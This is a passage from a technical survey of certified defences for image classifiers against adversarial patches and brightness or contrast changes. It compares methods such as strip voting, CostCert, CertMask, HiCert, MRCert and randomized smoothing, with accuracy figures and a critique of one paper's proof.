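A 19-pixel strip shows little of an object, so strip voting needs a classifier that can work with fragments. Levine and Feizi used a convolutional network and reached about 14% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch. Salman and colleagues switched to vision transformers, which can skip the hidden parts of the image and relate the visible parts to each other. They certified 18.3% of images with a ResNet-50 and 31.6% with a transformer of similar size. The larger ViT-B certified 38.3% and had 69.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Widening the strips to 37 pixels made the votes more accurate but let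 a patch overlap more strips. Accuracy on unaltered images rose to 73.2%, and certified accuracy stayed almost the same.

Strip voting certifies fewer images than PatchCleanser, but it tolerates some wrong votes, whereas PatchCleanser needs the right label on all 666 masked images. A defender can also run strip voting without choosing a patch size, then use the winning label's lead in votes to calculate how wide a patch each image can withstand. The patch can be as tall as the picture, since height does not affect how many vertical strips it touches.

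The method works only up to a maximum patch width. A 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 19-pixel strips, so a safe lead would have to exceed 228 votes, but there are only 224.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weaker guarantee is still possible for patches of this size. Its method, CostCert, guarantees only that the right label stays among the top k labels. In one example, "panda" has nine votes, "cat" four and "dog" four, and the patch can change three of the panda votes. Older methods compare the labels in pairs. Because either "cat" or "dog" could reach seven votes, leaving "panda" with six, these methods guarantee only that "panda" stays in the top three. But raising both rivals to six would take four votes, and the attacker can change only three, so "panda" must stay in the top two. On images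 with 96-pixel patches, CostCert kept a certified accuracy of up to 57.3%, while the accuracy certified by PatchGuard, an older method, fell to zero.

### One round of masks, and training for masks

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one. It places the masks so that exactly six hide any given patch. If the classifier's labels for the masked images disagree and one label occurs exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one. For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, the reported certified accuracy is 75.5%, more than 13 points above PatchCleanser's, with 84.5% accuracy on unaltered images.

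The argument for the 75.5% figure is incomplete. The paper's four theorems prove that the masks hide every patch often enough and bound how many masks this takes. None proves that the rule for combining the labels gives the right answer, and the rule appears to have a gap. For example, the classifier may output "dog" under all six masks that hide the patch, and again under a seventh that hides most of the patch and leaves too little to fool the classifier. "Dog" then occurs seven times, so the defence returns the most common label, which the attacker may control.

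The single round doesn't necessarily take less computation either. By the paper's formula, hiding every 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 masked images that PatchCleanser needs for certification.

Training the classifier on partly hidden images is a safer way to improve PatchCleanser, because the proof holds however the classifier was trained. Lyu and colleagues report that the best earlier certified accuracy for a transformer at the same patch size was 64.9%, achieved with this kind of training.

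The effect can be much larger when the important details are small. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs of 43 types, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of the unaltered signs correctly without the defence, but its certified accuracy with the defence was 4.8%. A mask in the middle can hide the digits of a speed limit, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. A smaller network had an error rate of about 3% with a mask at the border and 50 to 59% with a mask over the centre. With that network, the defence could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs.

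Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs hidden by random pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy on ResNet-50 rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while accuracy on unaltered signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. When they attacked the signs with real patches, the defence lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network misread so many masked signs. With the retrained network, accuracy was 85.7%.

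The starting point of 4.8% somewhat exaggerates the improvement because the ordinary network, unlike the classifiers in PatchCleanser, was not trained on images with random squares missing. The study used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once. The attack targeted the network without its defence, so an attack on the defended network could push accuracy below 85.7%, but not below 60.0% for patches of the permitted size.

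### Guaranteeing a warning

Some systems can hand a doubtful image to a person or switch to a safe mode. They don't need the right label under attack, as long as they get a warning whenever the label is wrong. Guaranteeing that warning is called certified detection, and one round of masks is enough for it.

The basic method warns if the label under any mask differs from the label of the whole image. It can certify an unaltered image if the classifier gives the right label under every mask. A patch that produces a wrong label must then trigger a warning, because the mask that hides it restores the right label.

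*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this to images that the classifier gets wrong under some masks. Its method, HiCert, also warns if the classifier's confidence under any mask falls below a threshold. It can certify an image if every wrong label under a mask has low confidence. If a patch makes the classifier err, the mask that hides the patch triggers a warning because it gives either the right label, which differs from the wrong one, or a wrong label with low confidence.

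The table gives results for a 2% patch on ImageNet, using a network with 82.5% accuracy. False alerts are warnings on unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. The last column is the share of all images that are correctly classified, certified and free of warnings.

| Method | Certified accuracy | False alerts | Certified, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
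| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every image that the network gets right, but it raises a false alert on almost half of them. Certified accuracy means little here without the rate of false alerts, because a detector that always gave a warning would certify everything and be useless. Zhou and colleagues argue that the trade-off is worthwhile where safety matters most. When HiCert gives no warning on an unaltered image, the label is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the basic method.

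These percentages are not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because PatchCleanser guarantees the right label. But they may help explain CertMask's 75.5%, since CertMask also uses a single round of masks and its certified accuracy is closer to the basic detection method's than to PatchCleanser's.

### Inputs that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser certifies test images that are known to be unaltered and whose correct labels are known. When a classifier is in use, an image may already carry a patch, and its correct label is unknown. The operator wants to know whether the original image would have received the same label.

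Suppose a defender could show that the defence would return the same label for every image that differs from the input by one patch. If the input carries a patch, the original is among those images, so the defence would give it the same label. The label could still be wrong, but the patch would not be the cause. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides such a certificate.

PatchCleanser's rule cannot certify an input that already carries a successful patch, because it requires every masked version to have the same label as the whole picture, and a successful patch makes them differ. MRCert therefore has a separate rule for inputs that seem to carry a patch. It looks for one mask under which the label stays the same whichever three masks the defender adds. Roughly, the first mask removes the patch that may be there, and the other three allow for a second patch.

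Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches, which cover 0.5% of the image. Among the pictures that fooled the undefended network, MRCert certified 35.1% with the right label. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none, as the theory predicts. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert certified 24.8%.

The extra masks reduce certified accuracy on unaltered images. It was 57.8% for 16-pixel patches, compared with 63.5% for PatchCURE, and 39.5% for 32-pixel patches, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. The guarantee also assumes that the image contains at most one patch of the permitted size.

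### Size, shape and number of patches

Every patch certificate depends on assumptions about the patch. The 64-pixel masks above hide any square of up to 32 pixels, but a 33-pixel patch starting at column 32 extends one column beyond each of the two nearest masks. A single exposed column may be too little to fool the classifier, but the proof no longer applies. Overestimating the patch size is safer and hardly affects PatchCleanser's accuracy on unaltered images, although certified accuracy falls gradually as the estimate grows.

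A mask hides an irregular sticker as long as the sticker fits inside the assumed square. Long, thin patches are harder to cover. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, from 1 by 224 pixels to 22 by 22, PatchCleanser needs masks based on six shapes, such as 5 by 224 and 23 by 38. For two patches, it must replace each single mask with a pair, and certification requires the right label under every combination of four masks. The table gives ViT-B/16's certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures.

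| What the attacker may use | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square, 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |

Allowing other shapes or a second patch lowers certified accuracy by about 18 points, even though the altered area stays the same. Certified accuracy also falls with larger patches, to 46.1% for a 64-pixel square and 20.5% for a 112-pixel square, which covers a quarter of the picture.

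*PatchCleanser* points out that defenders who train a model against norm-bounded attacks also have to choose a norm and a limit in advance. But an attacker who sticks patches to an object can choose their size, shape and number. Khanal and colleagues add that disturbances in medical images may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places at once, which the usual assumptions exclude.

### Brightness and contrast

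A recolouring attack changes the whole picture, so masks and strips offer no protection. When the colour rule has only a few parameters, however, a defender can certify a range of parameter values instead of a set of positions. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, did this for brightness and contrast, among other changes. Their attacker turns each value x into

eᵏ(x + b)

where b changes the brightness and k the contrast. Both are the same for every pixel.

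The defence makes many copies of the input, changes each at random in the same way, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose only the brightness changes. The defence draws its random shifts from a bell curve with standard deviation τ. If the attacker has already added b, a further random shift of r gives a total shift of b + r. The attack has therefore only moved the centre of the bell curve by b. If the defender would have seen one label for nearly all shifts around the old centre, that label must still win around a new centre close by. The guarantee holds for

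|b| < (τ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

p_A is the winning label's share of the random copies, and p_B is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point where a share p of the area under a standard bell curve lies to the left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.64 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.64. If τ = 0.3 and the winning label has 95% of the copies and the runner-up 5%, no brightness shift smaller than 0.3 × 1.64 = 0.49 can change the answer.

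Li and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet pictures. The undefended network had an accuracy of 74.4% on unaltered images.

| Permitted change | Undefended, under attack | Defended, under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 18.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |

For brightness, the defence's true robust accuracy on these pictures lies between the two bounds of 70.0% and 70.4%. A brightness shift of 0.4 is about 25 times the usual L-infinity limit for ImageNet.

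These certificates are slightly weaker than those for patches. The defender can't try every brightness, so Li and colleagues estimated the shares from 100,000 random copies of each image, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. The argument also requires that two brightness shifts combine exactly into one. Ordinary image files break this rule because values above 1 become 1, and darkening the image later can't restore the lost detail.

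### Recolouring that depends on the content

The same approach should work for a shift in hue, since hue is a position on a circle and two shifts add up. The approach gets harder to apply as colour rules become more flexible. A colour filter with 192 parameters or a ReColorAdv grid with 46,875 numbers gives the attacker many more directions, and two such rules do not combine by addition. An L-infinity certificate with a radius of 0.1 would cover the RGB version of ReColorAdv, but it would also have to cover independent noise of the same size, which is over six times the usual ImageNet limit.

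Attacks that recolour each region within plausible colours raise a more basic problem. A proof needs an exact set of permitted images, and researchers have not agreed which colours count as plausible. A defender could define the set with one segmentation network and a fixed colour range for each kind of object. But the defence would receive only the recoloured image, and the network might divide that differently from the original, for example by labelling a turquoise sky as sea. The defence's random colour shifts would then apply to different regions from the attacker's, and the two sets of shifts would no longer combine into a single shift for each region.

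### Comparison with L-infinity certificates

An L-infinity limit gives a defender an exact but very large set of images to certify. The attacker can change every pixel value separately, so the defender can't rely on part of the image being unaltered or describe the changes with a few parameters.

In random smoothing, the formula for brightness also works when the defender adds noise separately to every number in the image, with the L2 distance in place of |b|. To cover the whole L-infinity ball of radius 4/255, the certificate has to reach an L2 distance of 6.1. Even if one label wins 99.9% of the noisy copies and the runner-up has the remaining 0.1%, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 2, twice the full range from black to white. No classifier could recognise a photograph under so much noise. A brightness shift of 0.4 moves the image about 25 times as far, but its certificate only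 has to cover movement along a single line.

Interval bound propagation can handle an L-infinity limit directly, but here too the ranges widen from layer to layer. On ImageNet, researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy under attack. The best figure on the RobustBench leaderboard for a limit of 4/255 is 62.12%, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy because a stronger attack could lower it. PatchCleanser's similar figure of 62.1% for a 2% patch is a lower bound.

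None of these guarantees carries over to the others. A patch certificate does not cover faint noise over the whole picture, and a brightness certificate does not cover brightening followed by a little noise. Li and colleagues certified some combinations, such as rotation and brightness with added noise, but they limited the noise to an L2 distance of 0.05. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, that much noise changes each colour value by about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 255.
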